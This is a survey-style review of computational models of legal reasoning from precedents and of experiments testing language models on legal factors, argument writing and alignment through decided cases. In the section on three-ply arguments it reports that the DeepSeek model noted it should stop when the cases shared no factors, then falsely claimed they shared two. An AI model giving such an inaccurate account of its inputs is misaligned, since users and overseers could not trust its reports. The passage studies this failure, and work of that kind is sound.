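Both plaintiffs had taken security measures (F6) and had disclosed their information in negotiations (F1) to someone who knew it was confidential (F21). Only Mason's product was unique (F15), and only his could be reverse-engineered (F16). Only Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and a defendant with an identical product (F18). This gives seven arguments:

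| Argument | Made by | Target | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main argument:** F6 and F21 outweigh F1, so Mason should win | Mason | | No |
| **Preference:** F6 and F21 outweigh F1, because Bryce won | Mason | | No |
| **Reverse engineering:** only Mason's case has F16 | Distillery | Main argument | No |
| **Uniqueness:** F15 cancels F16 | Mason | Reverse engineering | Yes |
| **Agreement:** only Bryce had F4 | Distillery | Preference | No |
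| **Security:** F6 substitutes for F4 | Mason | Agreement | Yes |
| **Identical products:** only Bryce had F18 | Distillery | Preference | Yes |

Nothing attacks the arguments about uniqueness, security and identical products, so all three stand. The uniqueness argument defeats the one about reverse engineering, and the security argument defeats the one about the agreement. Mason has therefore answered two of the three distinctions. But nothing in the hierarchy helps him answer F18, so the argument about identical products defeats the preference. The main argument depends on the preference, so it is defeated too.

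This means only that Bryce's case is not enough to justify a decision for Mason, not that the distillery should win. The real jury found for Mason but awarded him only one dollar.

The result depends on whether F18 is listed as a factor. Desai and Ashley's version of the case includes it, which makes F18 a shared factor and removes the last distinction. Every remaining attack then has an answer, so the main argument stands. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the products may have been identical in both cases, and that the analyst left F18 out of Mason's because it was too obvious to mention.

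Mason could also narrow the comparison to a single issue. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) applies the schemes to one legal issue at a time, and in its list F18 is relevant only to whether the defendant used the information. If the distillery admits using the recipe, F18 no longer matters. But Bryce's case has no factors on whether the information was valuable, so Mason would need another precedent on that issue.

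The two replies that succeeded are also weaker than they look in the table. Uniqueness cancels reverse engineering simply because both factors belong to the same branch of the hierarchy and favour opposite sides; nobody has to show that uniqueness is strong enough. The security argument is more doubtful. Both plaintiffs had taken security measures, so Mason is replacing a strength that only Bryce had with one that they shared. A lawyer for the distillery would reply that Bryce had two signs of effort and Mason had only one.

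Wyner and colleagues noticed part of this problem. It is worse for the plaintiff if competitors know its information (F20) than if they could merely have obtained it elsewhere (F24), so F24 in a precedent is a poor substitute for F20 in the current case. They suggested giving every factor a position between −10 (most favourable to the defendant) and 10 (most favourable to the plaintiff). In their illustration, F20 is at −6 and F24 at −4. The defendant could then undercut the substitution by showing that F20 favours the defendant more strongly. This blocks some bad substitutions, but the numbers are as hard to justify as VJAP's weights.

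### A game with unequal burdens

Prakken and Sartor's 1998 dialogue game settles conflicts between arguments. It is meant to test a claim rather than imitate a real courtroom exchange. A proponent opens with an argument for the claim, and an opponent tries to refute it. *Formalizing Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents* (Prakken, 1998) sets out the rules. The players take turns, each new argument must be a valid reply to an earlier one, and the proponent may not use the same argument twice. A player with no moves left loses that line of the dispute.

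As Roth explains, the opponent's argument only has to defeat the one it answers, while the proponent's reply must defeat the opponent's argument without being defeated by it in return. Suppose a tax authority claims that a man has not changed his fiscal domicile because he was abroad only briefly, and he replies that he sold his house. If nothing ranks these two arguments, each defeats the other. The man's reply therefore succeeds, and the authority has to show that its argument is stronger, perhaps by citing a precedent. If the man were the one claiming a change of domicile, he would have to show that his argument was stronger.

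*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) distinguishes two burdens in real trials: providing evidence and convincing the judges. In the game, the burden simply falls on whoever makes the claim.

Players can introduce new rules from precedents as they go along, and can broaden those rules. In Prakken's example about fiscal domicile, the authority can use its precedent against a foreigner by dropping the citizenship condition. The foreigner can distinguish the precedent weakly, by arguing that the shortened rule does not apply to people without citizenship. This attacks the inference, like an undercut. He can also distinguish it strongly, by arguing that people without citizenship *have* changed domicile. This is a rebuttal, so its success depends on a priority between the two rules.

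When a player drops a condition from a rule, the opponent can object that the condition is missing. Roth points out that if the game takes account of every distinction a player *could* make, no analogy can justify a conclusion. Prakken and Sartor therefore also define who is winning based on the arguments the players have actually made, and they leave it to the judge to add priorities. This fits litigation, where a lawyer who overlooks a distinction may lose because of it, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what the precedents require. The later schemes improve on it by letting a plaintiff answer a distinction by downplaying it, so an analogy can survive even when the defendant raises every available distinction.

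### Arguing about whether a factor is present

Mason's dispute was about whether F18 belonged in the list, and courts face similar disputes. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give three examples from trade secret law in *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*. In *Arco v Chemcast* (1980), the plaintiff argued that the defendant's product was identical to its own. The court disagreed, which left only pro-defendant factors, so there was nothing to weigh. *Technicon v Curtis 1000* (1984) depended on whether anyone could reverse-engineer the information, and the court held that they could not, given how much time the defendant had spent trying. In *Space Aero*, the court held that former employees had been in a confidential relationship with their employer even without a nondisclosure agreement.

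Bench-Capon and Atkinson call these ascription precedents, because they guide later courts on when a factor is present. If Mason argued that F18 applied to his cocktail, *Arco* would be relevant to how similar the two drinks had to be.

They propose four schemes for arguing from facts to factors:

| Scheme | Example | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, so F4 is present | The agreement did not mention this information |
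| Switching point | Sending drawings to about 100 outsiders counted as disclosure (F10) in *National Rejectors*, so sending them to 150 does too | In another precedent, 200 was not enough |
| Trade-off | The defendant saved less money than in one precedent but more time, so it still gained a competitive advantage (F8) | A third precedent does not fit this rate of exchange |
| Analogy | An employee knew that the information was confidential (F21), so a subcontractor's employee did too | A subcontractor's relationship with the owner is more temporary |

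The trade-off scheme draws a line through precedents. In one of Bench-Capon and Atkinson's invented precedents, the defendant saved $500,000 and 8 months, and in another $100,000 and 24 months. Both courts found a competitive advantage. If m is the money saved in units of $100,000 and t is the number of months, both precedents lie on the line

4m + t = 28.

A defendant who saved $300,000 and 20 months scores 32, which is above the line, so F8 (competitive advantage) is present. A defendant who saved the same amount of money but only 14 months scores 26, so F8 is absent. But it does not follow from the precedents that F8 is absent, because they show only that two savings were large enough, not that a smaller one would be too small. One critical question is whether the line could be lower. If it were at 26, the second defendant would also have a competitive advantage, and only a precedent in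 which a court found no such advantage could rule this out.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, use a single scheme that also records where each rule comes from. It has three premises:

1. The current case has a certain fact.
2. There is a justification for treating some other fact as an instance of the factor.
3. The fact in the current case points to the factor at least as strongly as that other fact.

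The justification can be a precedent, a legal commentary, the definition of a word, or a bare contention that nobody has accepted yet. In *Pierson v Post*, Post was in hot pursuit of a fox, and the question was whether the fox counted as caught. On one reading of the Roman emperor Justinian, an animal is not caught even when its capture is inevitable, so an animal that is only being pursued is certainly not caught. The jurist Pufendorf counted a wounded animal as caught, but this did not help Post, who had not wounded the fox. Livingston, the judge who sided with Post, could only contend that hot pursuit was enough.

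Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a commentary should normally outrank a contention. But Livingston also objected that Justinian was too ancient to be an authority. They treat this objection as an undercut, so it defeats the argument from Justinian despite his higher rank. The court then had to choose between Livingston's contention and the opposite one, and its choice became a precedent for later hunters.

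Their version of Livingston's objection excludes every commentary from before 1400. An analyst chooses this cut-off, and that choice can decide the dispute by itself because an undercut needs no ranking. They do want such choices to be open to debate, and suggest that a lawyer should be able to ask whether an analyst is biased or whether other analysts agree.

### Where the choices are

Prakken and colleagues use the schemes to show where a court has a choice. A judge may prefer one precedent to another when they conflict, but may not dismiss a distinction just because the plaintiff's argument seems stronger overall. The plaintiff first has to find something that substitutes for the distinguishing factor or cancels it. The judge can decide whether that answer is strong enough only when the defendant disputes it.

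An auditor can follow the reasoning in the same way. If a program refuses to apply Bryce's case to Mason's, its record shows that F18 was the reason and that nobody answered it. Prakken and colleagues also prove that the conclusions a program accepts together never contradict each other. But the list of factors can still be wrong even when the conclusions are consistent, so an auditor has to check it against the facts of the case.

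The schemes are less useful when no precedent supplies a preference. Bench-Capon and Atkinson write that judges may then appeal to widely shared values, draw an analogy with another area of law, warn of a flood of lawsuits, or leave the matter to the legislature. They exclude these arguments and limit their schemes to settled law because, they argue, landmark cases are rare. That limit is reasonable for trade secrets law, but less so for a new area of law, which has few precedents to cite.

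Outside law, researchers have used argument schemes like those for citing and distinguishing cases to explain how a machine-learning program classifies mushrooms as poisonous. Past examples work well as precedents there, because whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on anyone's preferences. They work less well for a group choosing a restaurant. The group also weighs reasons for and against, but last week's choice does not bind them, and they may want a change.

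The other limitation is the amount of work the schemes require. Even to compare Mason with Bryce, someone had to list each side's factors and connect them in a hierarchy, which the schemes treat as beyond dispute. The analyst must also know which factors exclude each other. Under CATO's instructions, F20 does not apply if competitors learned the information only because the plaintiff disclosed it; F10 applies instead. Arguing about the factors themselves requires still more information, including the points on each dimension, the rules that connect them to factors, and the date and court of every precedent.

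In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose combining machine learning with a structured model of the law. They argue that an explanation of a decision must include why each factor is present. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models to argue from cases that have not been reduced to factors.

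## What language models can do with factors and precedents

CATO, IBP and the argument schemes all start from handwritten lists of factors, which has kept their case bases small. A language model can read a court's opinion and write an argument about it, so it might replace the analyst who lists the factors, the program that reasons from them, or both. Researchers have tested three abilities separately: finding factors in a text, judging which differences between cases matter, and writing the argument. A model can be good at one and poor at another, and a fluent argument may hide the weakness.

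### Finding factors in a text

Ashley and Brüninghaus tried to automate the analyst's reading long before language models could do it. Their program SMILE learned to recognise CATO's factors in case summaries written by law students. It made many mistakes, which is largely why IBP's accuracy fell to 64 per cent when it relied on SMILE. SMILE had fewer than 200 cases to learn from, and the same factor can be described in many ways. For example, one summary might mention a locked laboratory and another a visitors' book, and both are security measures (F6).

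A language model needs no such training, because the user can put the definition of each factor in the prompt. Ashley's group at Pittsburgh has tested this on US decisions about drug searches, in which a court had to decide whether the police had reasonable suspicion when they detained a motorist. Experts in the group had already drawn up a list of factors for these cases. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, also wanted to know whether a model could produce a list of its own. They worked with 174 opinions, in four steps:

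1. A model picked out the part of each opinion that contains the court's analysis and conclusion.
2. A model read 50 of these extracts, ten at a time, and proposed rough factors. The prompt explained what a factor is, with CATO's disclosure in negotiations (F1) as the example, but gave only the legal question about drug stops.
3. Either a person new to the subject or a model merged the rough factors into a final list. One entry, "nervous behavior and evasive answers", covers sweating, shaking, avoiding eye contact and changing one's story.
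4. A model marked which factors on the list were present in each case, and two standard statistical methods learned to predict the court's decision from them.

The courts found reasonable suspicion in 71 per cent of the cases, so a program that always predicted suspicion would be right 71 per cent of the time. Gray and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance:

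| Who drew up the list | Who marked the cases | Scores of the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | An expert | 0.56 and 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 and 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 and 0.41 |
| A model, then a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 and 0.46 |
| A model, then a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| A model alone | Llama 3 | 0.24 and near 0 |
| A model alone | GPT-4o | 0.36 and 0.20 |

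When Llama 3 used the experts' list, its markings were almost as useful for prediction as an expert's. Lists that a model produced alone did worst overall, although with GPT-4o the difference was small and one of the two methods reversed it. A few different predictions could change this ranking, because the methods were tested on a fifth of the cases, about 35, and the court would have rejected the officer's suspicion in only about ten of those.

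The experiment also revealed a possible new factor, or a refinement of an old one, that was not on the experts' list. This may matter more than the scores, because courts sometimes treat a kind of fact as relevant for the first time. The group has since returned to matters of degree as well. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes prompts that have a model identify a factor's magnitude, or how strongly it applies in a case.

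### Looking for factors inside the model

A model that marks F16 in a text may have understood that someone could reverse-engineer the product, or it may have reacted to familiar wording. To investigate this, in October 2026 Zhang and Ashley studied the activations of three small open models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Zhang and Ashley tested whether they could be used to identify which of CATO's 26 factors a passage contains.

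Zhang and Ashley had one language model write nearly 8,000 passages of two to four sentences, a second label them, and a third settle disagreements. In one passage, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which is an example of factor F19 (no security measures). Human review of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. For each factor, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations. They also used sparse autoencoders, which represent the activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A layer may have 65,536 such features, and they tested whether a single one could identify a factor.

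They scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage that contains the factor than to one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 10 passages that contain F16 and 20 that do not, there are 200 pairs, and a classifier that orders 190 correctly has an AUC of 0.95.

| What the classifier could use | Mean AUC in the three models |
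|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| The best single feature | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| The best five features | about 0.99 |
| All activations of a layer | close to 1 |
| Only the words of the passage, with no language model | close to 1 |

In the last row, a classifier that only weighs words and pairs of words also tells the passages apart almost perfectly, which makes the other results much less impressive. The same procedure generated the training and test passages, so typical wording probably recurred in both. The activations clearly carry information about the factors, but the experiment cannot separate the legal concept from its usual vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley suggest a better test, with passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

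Some factors also shared a feature. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best predictor of both whether anyone *could* reverse-engineer the product (F16) and whether the defendant *did* (F25). That difference matters in court, but confusing the two factors barely lowers a score averaged over all passages, because F16 passages make up less than 4 per cent of those that a classifier for F25 has to reject. A classifier that could not tell the two factors apart, but was otherwise perfect, would still have an AUC of about 0.98.

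An AUC also measures only ranking. Producing a list of factors requires a cut-off score, and Zhang and Ashley have not yet reported how many errors a given cut-off would produce. They have not tested whether suppressing a feature makes the model overlook the factor when it writes about a case, so the models may not use these features at all.

### Judging which differences matter

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested language models on the skill that CATO taught to students. The models received two cases as lists of four factors each, so they had no text to interpret. For the harder tasks they also received CATO's factor hierarchy, written out as a diagram in text form. There were three tasks, with 253 instances of each:

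1. List every distinction between the current case and the precedent.
2. Judge a single distinction: can one side emphasise it, and can the other downplay it?
3. List every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

A conventional program applied the rules to each instance and supplied the correct answers. These are the percentages that the models got right:

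| Model | Listing distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 86 | 22 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 65 | 11 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100 | 30 | 0 |

In one of the paper's examples, a company sues a former employee who knew that its information was confidential (F21). But the company had taken no security measures (F19) and had waived confidentiality (F23). The employee's lawyer cites a precedent that the defendant won, in which F19 was the only factor.

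The only distinction is F21, a strength that the earlier plaintiff lacked. The waiver, F23, is also new, but it weakens the current plaintiff's position, so the plaintiff cannot use it to distinguish the precedent. In the hierarchy, F21 supports the conclusion that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the precedent supports that conclusion, so the plaintiff can emphasise the difference and the defendant cannot downplay it. The correct answer to the third task is therefore F21 alone. A model that answered "F21 and F23" would score zero, as would one that listed nothing, because the answer must match the whole set exactly.

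Exact matching is a strict way to score the third task, but it does not fully explain GPT-5's fall from 92 per cent to 23. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right in about 52 per cent of instances. The distinctions in the third task may have been harder to judge, or the model may have lost track when handling several at once. Qwen3's fall to 34 per cent is about what repeated errors would produce, since four judgments at 79 per cent each would all be correct 38 per cent of the time.

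In one instance, gpt-oss-120b correctly found four distinctions but wrongly called one of them, identical products (F18), significant. It missed that the opponent could downplay this difference under the benchmark's rules, because the precedent involved invasive techniques (F22), which support one of the same legal issues as F18 in the hierarchy. CATO itself might not have downplayed the difference this way, because its rules of thumb exclude most parallels at the level of legal issues.

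The example about the former employee raises a more basic objection to the answer key. IBP treats a complete lack of security measures as a knock-out factor, and a plaintiff who has not kept the information secret loses regardless of what the defendant knew. The defendant's lawyer could accept that F21 is a real difference and reply that it concerns a different issue, but the benchmark's rules do not provide for this reply. A perfect score would show that a model can follow a long set of stated rules without error, which is useful, but not that it can tell which differences would matter to a judge.

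The paper's title refers to the finding that models often wrote longer reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. When judging single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) before wrong answers and 3,081 before right ones. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens before wrong answers on both of the harder tasks. Hard problems take longer and produce more mistakes, so the pattern does not mean that reasoning does harm. Qwen3 did better with reasoning, scoring 79 per cent compared with 30 per cent without it.

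All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may score higher. The test is easy to repeat, since a program generates both the cases and the answers.

### Writing three-ply arguments

The Pittsburgh group has also asked language models to write the three plies of a HYPO argument: an argument, a response and a rebuttal. In a pilot study, Morgan Gray, Li Zhang and Ashley found that models could produce arguments with the right structure but did not always stick to the facts or the instructions. Human readers had to evaluate the arguments.

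Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) automated the evaluation in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*. They gave eight models a current case and two precedents, each as a list of about twelve factors. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the factors that each model's argument attributed to each case, and a program compared them with the original lists. A factor counted as invented if the argument attributed it to a case that did not have it, even if one of the other two did.

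The models were also told to stop, and to use a set phrase, if the current case had no factor in common with a precedent. Thirty sets of cases tested this. The next table gives the results, with the first two columns taken from 30 ordinary sets:

| Model | Share of available factors used | Share of cited factors that were invented | Times it stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | under 1% | 26 |
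| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 73% | 11% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69% | 5% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 11% | 0 |
| Qwen QwQ | 61% | 12% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 5% | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 7% | 0 |

The percentages for invented factors are approximate, and they make the models look worse than the published ones do. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of inventions by the number of factors in the three cases, which gives every model an accuracy above 90 per cent. That measure favours models that cite few factors, because they have few chances to invent one. The percentages here are instead based on the number of factors each model cited, and roughly one in eight of those cited by Qwen QwQ was invented.

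The share of available factors used is harder to interpret, because a good argument should leave some out. In a small example from the paper, the three cases have nine factors between them:

| Case | Factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Current case | Nondisclosure agreement (F4), unspecific agreement (F5), waiver (F23) | Undecided |
| Plaintiff's precedent | Bribe (F2), F4, reverse-engineerable (F16) | Plaintiff |
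| Defendant's precedent | F2, F5, restrictions on outsiders (F12) | Defendant |

The plaintiff cites the first precedent because of F4. The defendant distinguishes it by the bribe in that case and by the current plaintiff's two weaknesses, F5 and F23, then cites the other precedent because of F5. The plaintiff answers that the plaintiff in that second case had no nondisclosure agreement. This argument includes every point that CATO's definition of a distinction allows, yet it uses only six of the nine factors, or 67 per cent. To score higher, a model would have to use factors such as F16 in the plaintiff's precedent. A defendant who offered F16 as a distinction would be making the beginner's mistake that CATO was built to correct, because the plaintiff in that precedent won despite F16. The mistake would still raise the score, which depends on whether a factor is present and not on whether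 it helps the side that cites it.

The most serious problem is failing to stop when the precedents offer no basis for an argument. HYPO cannot make this error, since it never cites a precedent without a shared dimension that favours its side. GPT-4o stopped in most such cases, but in one it argued for the plaintiff from invasive techniques (F22) and deception (F26), which were present in the current case but not in the precedents. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then falsely claimed that the two cases shared two factors.

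GPT-4o's failure contained no false facts, so checking each fact would not have revealed it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, similarly argues that a real source can be cited for a claim it does not support. The grading prompt in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) checks for this by classifying answers as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. It does not count an overlap in topic as support.

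A second model can catch some of these errors. In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) added two language models as reviewers. One, the factor analyst, looks for invented factors and can end the argument if the cases give no basis for it. The other suggests improvements in style and in the use of the facts. The first model may then revise its draft once. Zhang and Ashley compared this system with a single model, a single model with more careful instructions, and two models that argued against each other without reviewers. They found that the system with reviewers invented fewer factors, used more of the available ones, and was better at stopping when the cases gave no basis for an argument.

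In areas with no ready-made list of factors, researchers can compare generated arguments with what lawyers said in court. *ArgAssist* (2026) does this for insurance disputes. Its arguments came closer to the real ones when the system strengthened them with relevant statutes and earlier cases. This comparison is a reasonable first test, although the lawyer may have missed a better argument.

### Arguing from cases nobody has coded

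Tests that use lists of factors don't require a model to read the text of cases. In December 2025, *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* tested a system that takes the new case as a list of factors and the precedents as ordinary text. The experiment used invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as insufficient income or a long and stable employment history.

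The system assigns a language model to each precedent and asks it two questions. Do the new applicant's factors cover everything in this precedent? If so, which of them does the precedent contain? A symbolic program then decides the new case as follows:

1. It starts from a default outcome, either approval or rejection.
2. It ignores any precedent that has a factor the new case lacks.
3. If two of the remaining precedents conflict and one has all the factors of the other and more, the more specific one defeats the more general one. Any precedent with the opposite outcome can defeat the default in the same way.
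4. The default stands if it survives these attacks. Otherwise the outcome is the opposite.

Suppose the bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another with a limited credit history, a low income and a stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval does not count, because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the stable job. The rejection does count, so the program rejects the application whichever default it started from. Horty's result model would leave the bank free to approve it, because the good relationship is a strength that the rejected applicant lacked, whereas the program ignores which side a factor favours.

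The researchers compared this hybrid with a single prompt that gave the model all the cases at once, either with or without instructions on the method. The correct answer was whatever the symbolic program would conclude from perfectly coded cases. These are GPT-4o's results, with the score for a default of rejection first and for a default of approval second:

| Factors in the new case | Hybrid | Single prompt | Single prompt with the method |
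|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% / 46% | 54% / 60% | 64% / 54% |
| 8 | 74% / 66% | 46% / 62% | 52% / 48% |
| 10 | 98% / 96% | 18% / 80% | 28% / 44% |

The researchers conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The results from single prompts partly support this, because the model sometimes just counted the factors for and against, even when it was instructed to ignore which side a factor favoured.

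But a simpler explanation for the hybrid's improvement is that a new case with all ten factors covers every precedent, so the answer to the first question is always yes. With six factors, only about one precedent in 16 is relevant, and the models tended to say yes too often. The program then reasoned correctly from irrelevant precedents. Most of the hybrid's errors with small cases therefore come from the models' reading, and these errors make it worse than a single prompt.

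The design made the model's reading task harder than necessary. The model had to judge whether a list "covers" a story, which requires it to notice facts that are not on the list. It could instead have marked all ten factors in each precedent and left the program to check whether the new case included them. The researchers avoided this because they wanted to keep the details of irrelevant precedents private and to handle factors that nobody had listed in advance. A bank with its own records and a fixed list of factors would not need either precaution.

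### Who should compare the cases

Ashley now calls models built from hand-coded legal knowledge "passé", but thinks that argument schemes can still guide prompts and form part of hybrid systems. The experiments support a hybrid in which a language model reads the cases, a conventional program compares them, and a language model writes the prose. Once the factors are in a list, one line of code can find the ones that two cases share, without error. That line would have stopped all eight models in the hopeless cases. The factor analyst in Zhang and Ashley's system does the same job with a language model, which takes more computation and is less reliable.

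This division depends on accurate reading. In both the IBP tests with SMILE and the credit card experiment, a sound procedure failed because it received the wrong facts. A person could check the list of factors before the program uses it, which would be easier if the model quoted the passage that supports each one.

A program also needs every assumption stated explicitly. *Know Your Limits* tests how well language models determine what follows from the text of a contract. It compares models working alone with models that translate the problem into logic, including a version that passes the logic to a solver. A substantial share of the legally sound inferences did not follow strictly from the text, because they relied on unstated assumptions. A lawyer supplies such assumptions without noticing, and a language model may do so too, but a solver will reject the inference until somebody adds them.

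Better models may soon compare coded cases as reliably as a program, if they do not already. The program would still be worth keeping because its record shows how it reached the result. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns that the legal citations in a model's answer are not enough to show that its reasoning relied on them. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026) address the same concern by having teams of models build arguments inside a formal framework, so that users can verify and contest them (*Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning*).

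A language model may be most useful for questioning a case's list of factors, a task CATO could not help with. A model that has read the opinion could do this, as CATO's students did when they doubted that there had been a bribe in the Motorola dispute. But a benchmark that treats a fixed list as correct cannot measure how well a model questions it.

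## Aligning language models with decided cases

In these experiments, language models generated arguments about disputes between people. Researchers have also used decided cases to guide a model's own behavior, such as whether it answers a risky request or removes a comment from an online forum. This is one approach to alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

### A problem that judges already had

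Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that alignment shares its central problem with jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide cases. In both fields, people write general instructions for a powerful decision-maker, who must later apply them to situations nobody foresaw. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a behaviour policy, sets the goal of creating models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". "Useful" and "safe" have a penumbra of debatable cases, as "vehicle" does in Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park.

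Caputo discusses two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model makes these comparisons by following written principles. The public can examine written principles more easily than thousands of individual preferences, but the model still has to interpret the principles. Anthropic's researchers tested the single principle of doing what is good for humanity, and warned that a model's interpretation of it would depend on the model's training data.

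Decided cases could narrow the range of interpretations of a word like "fair" by giving a model examples of what people consider fair, which should make its answers easier for its developer to predict. Caputo takes another argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For instance, they may all think that a website should treat children differently from adults but disagree about why. A collection of cases can record what they agree on without requiring a shared principle.

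Caputo also compares precedents with training data, since both supply patterns for later decisions. This comparison is looser, because a judge must follow a binding precedent even if it seems wrong, whereas most training text contains no decision and only makes some answers more likely. The comparison works better when the training data consists of cases that people have deliberately chosen and decided.

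### Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang 2025, first circulated in 2023) tested the use of precedents on two tasks. The first was to predict whether moderators of a Reddit forum would keep or remove a comment. The second was to predict how toxic a particular group of people would rate a social media post on a scale from 1 to 5. Each case consists of the text and the group's past decision about it, without factors or reasons.

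The method has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A program converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the current one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. The language model considers one past case at a time.
3. **Judge.** The system combines the decisions in the selected precedents to decide the current case.

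Chen and Zhang compared this with giving people or language models the written guidelines for the task and asking for a decision. They recruited 35 members of the Reddit forums and 60 people from a survey platform. An answer was correct if it matched the group's actual decision. The table shows how many percentage points precedents added to accuracy:

| Group whose decisions they tried to match | People | Language model |
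|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole forum | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the comparison favored the precedents. They came from the same group whose decisions the system had to match, while the guidelines contained no information about how the group had applied them. The experiment therefore shows that past decisions contain useful information that the guidelines lack, but it leaves open whether cases would still do better if the guidelines described the group's practice equally well.

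In another test, the participants who had selected precedents also gave their own final decision, which did not have to agree with those precedents. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. The benefit came from making the selected cases determine the outcome, not from reading them alone. The AmItheAsshole forum was again an exception, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than those based on the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are unusually lenient in ambiguous cases, which might make precedents less useful. They could not run this test on a language model because the precedents did not all fit into its prompt, but current models can handle much longer prompts.

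These precedents bind in a weaker sense than a court's. A court must identify a relevant difference to distinguish a precedent, but here the decision-maker can reject any case without giving a reason. A precedent has force only after the decision-maker accepts that it applies. Chen and Zhang chose this simplification because writing out a full argument for every case would take too much work. They cite Ashley's research on HYPO and suggest that fuller reasoning by analogy could improve the method.

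Retrieval by embedding also has the weakness that *MacPherson* illustrates, since the cases with the most similar descriptions may not be the relevant ones. The selection step can discard a misleading case but cannot recover a relevant one that the search missed. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was unpredictable when they retrieved only one to three cases. Accuracy levelled off at three or five cases for some groups but was still rising at ten for the games forum.

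### Case Repositories

A developer deciding how a model should answer legal questions may have very few cases to draw on, unlike a forum with years of moderation records. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to create cases, using legal advice as their example. Like Chen and Zhang, they worked at the University of Washington, and OpenAI funded the project.

The researchers began with 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Its games are free, but it shows advertisements and sells user data.

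In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the questions in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of response: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that refers the user to a professional, general advice, a detailed answer with specific facts, and a follow-up question. They then explained which aspects of a question affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, what kind of data it collects, whether any users are children, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

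Feng and colleagues call these aspects key dimensions, and they had the language model GPT-4 vary a question along one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it wrote three versions, in which they collect no data, collect data independently, or share it with the company. HYPO also modified cases along dimensions, but each of its dimensions had an end that was more favourable to one side. The dimensions listed for the game company have no such direction. The list does not indicate, for example, whether the presence of children calls for a refusal, a more careful answer or a follow-up question.

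Members of the public were to supply this information by scoring the responses to each version from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were, how likely they were to harm the rater, and how likely they were to harm others who asked the same question. They could also correct versions that made no sense. A complete case contains a question and people's judgments about which kinds of answer are appropriate.

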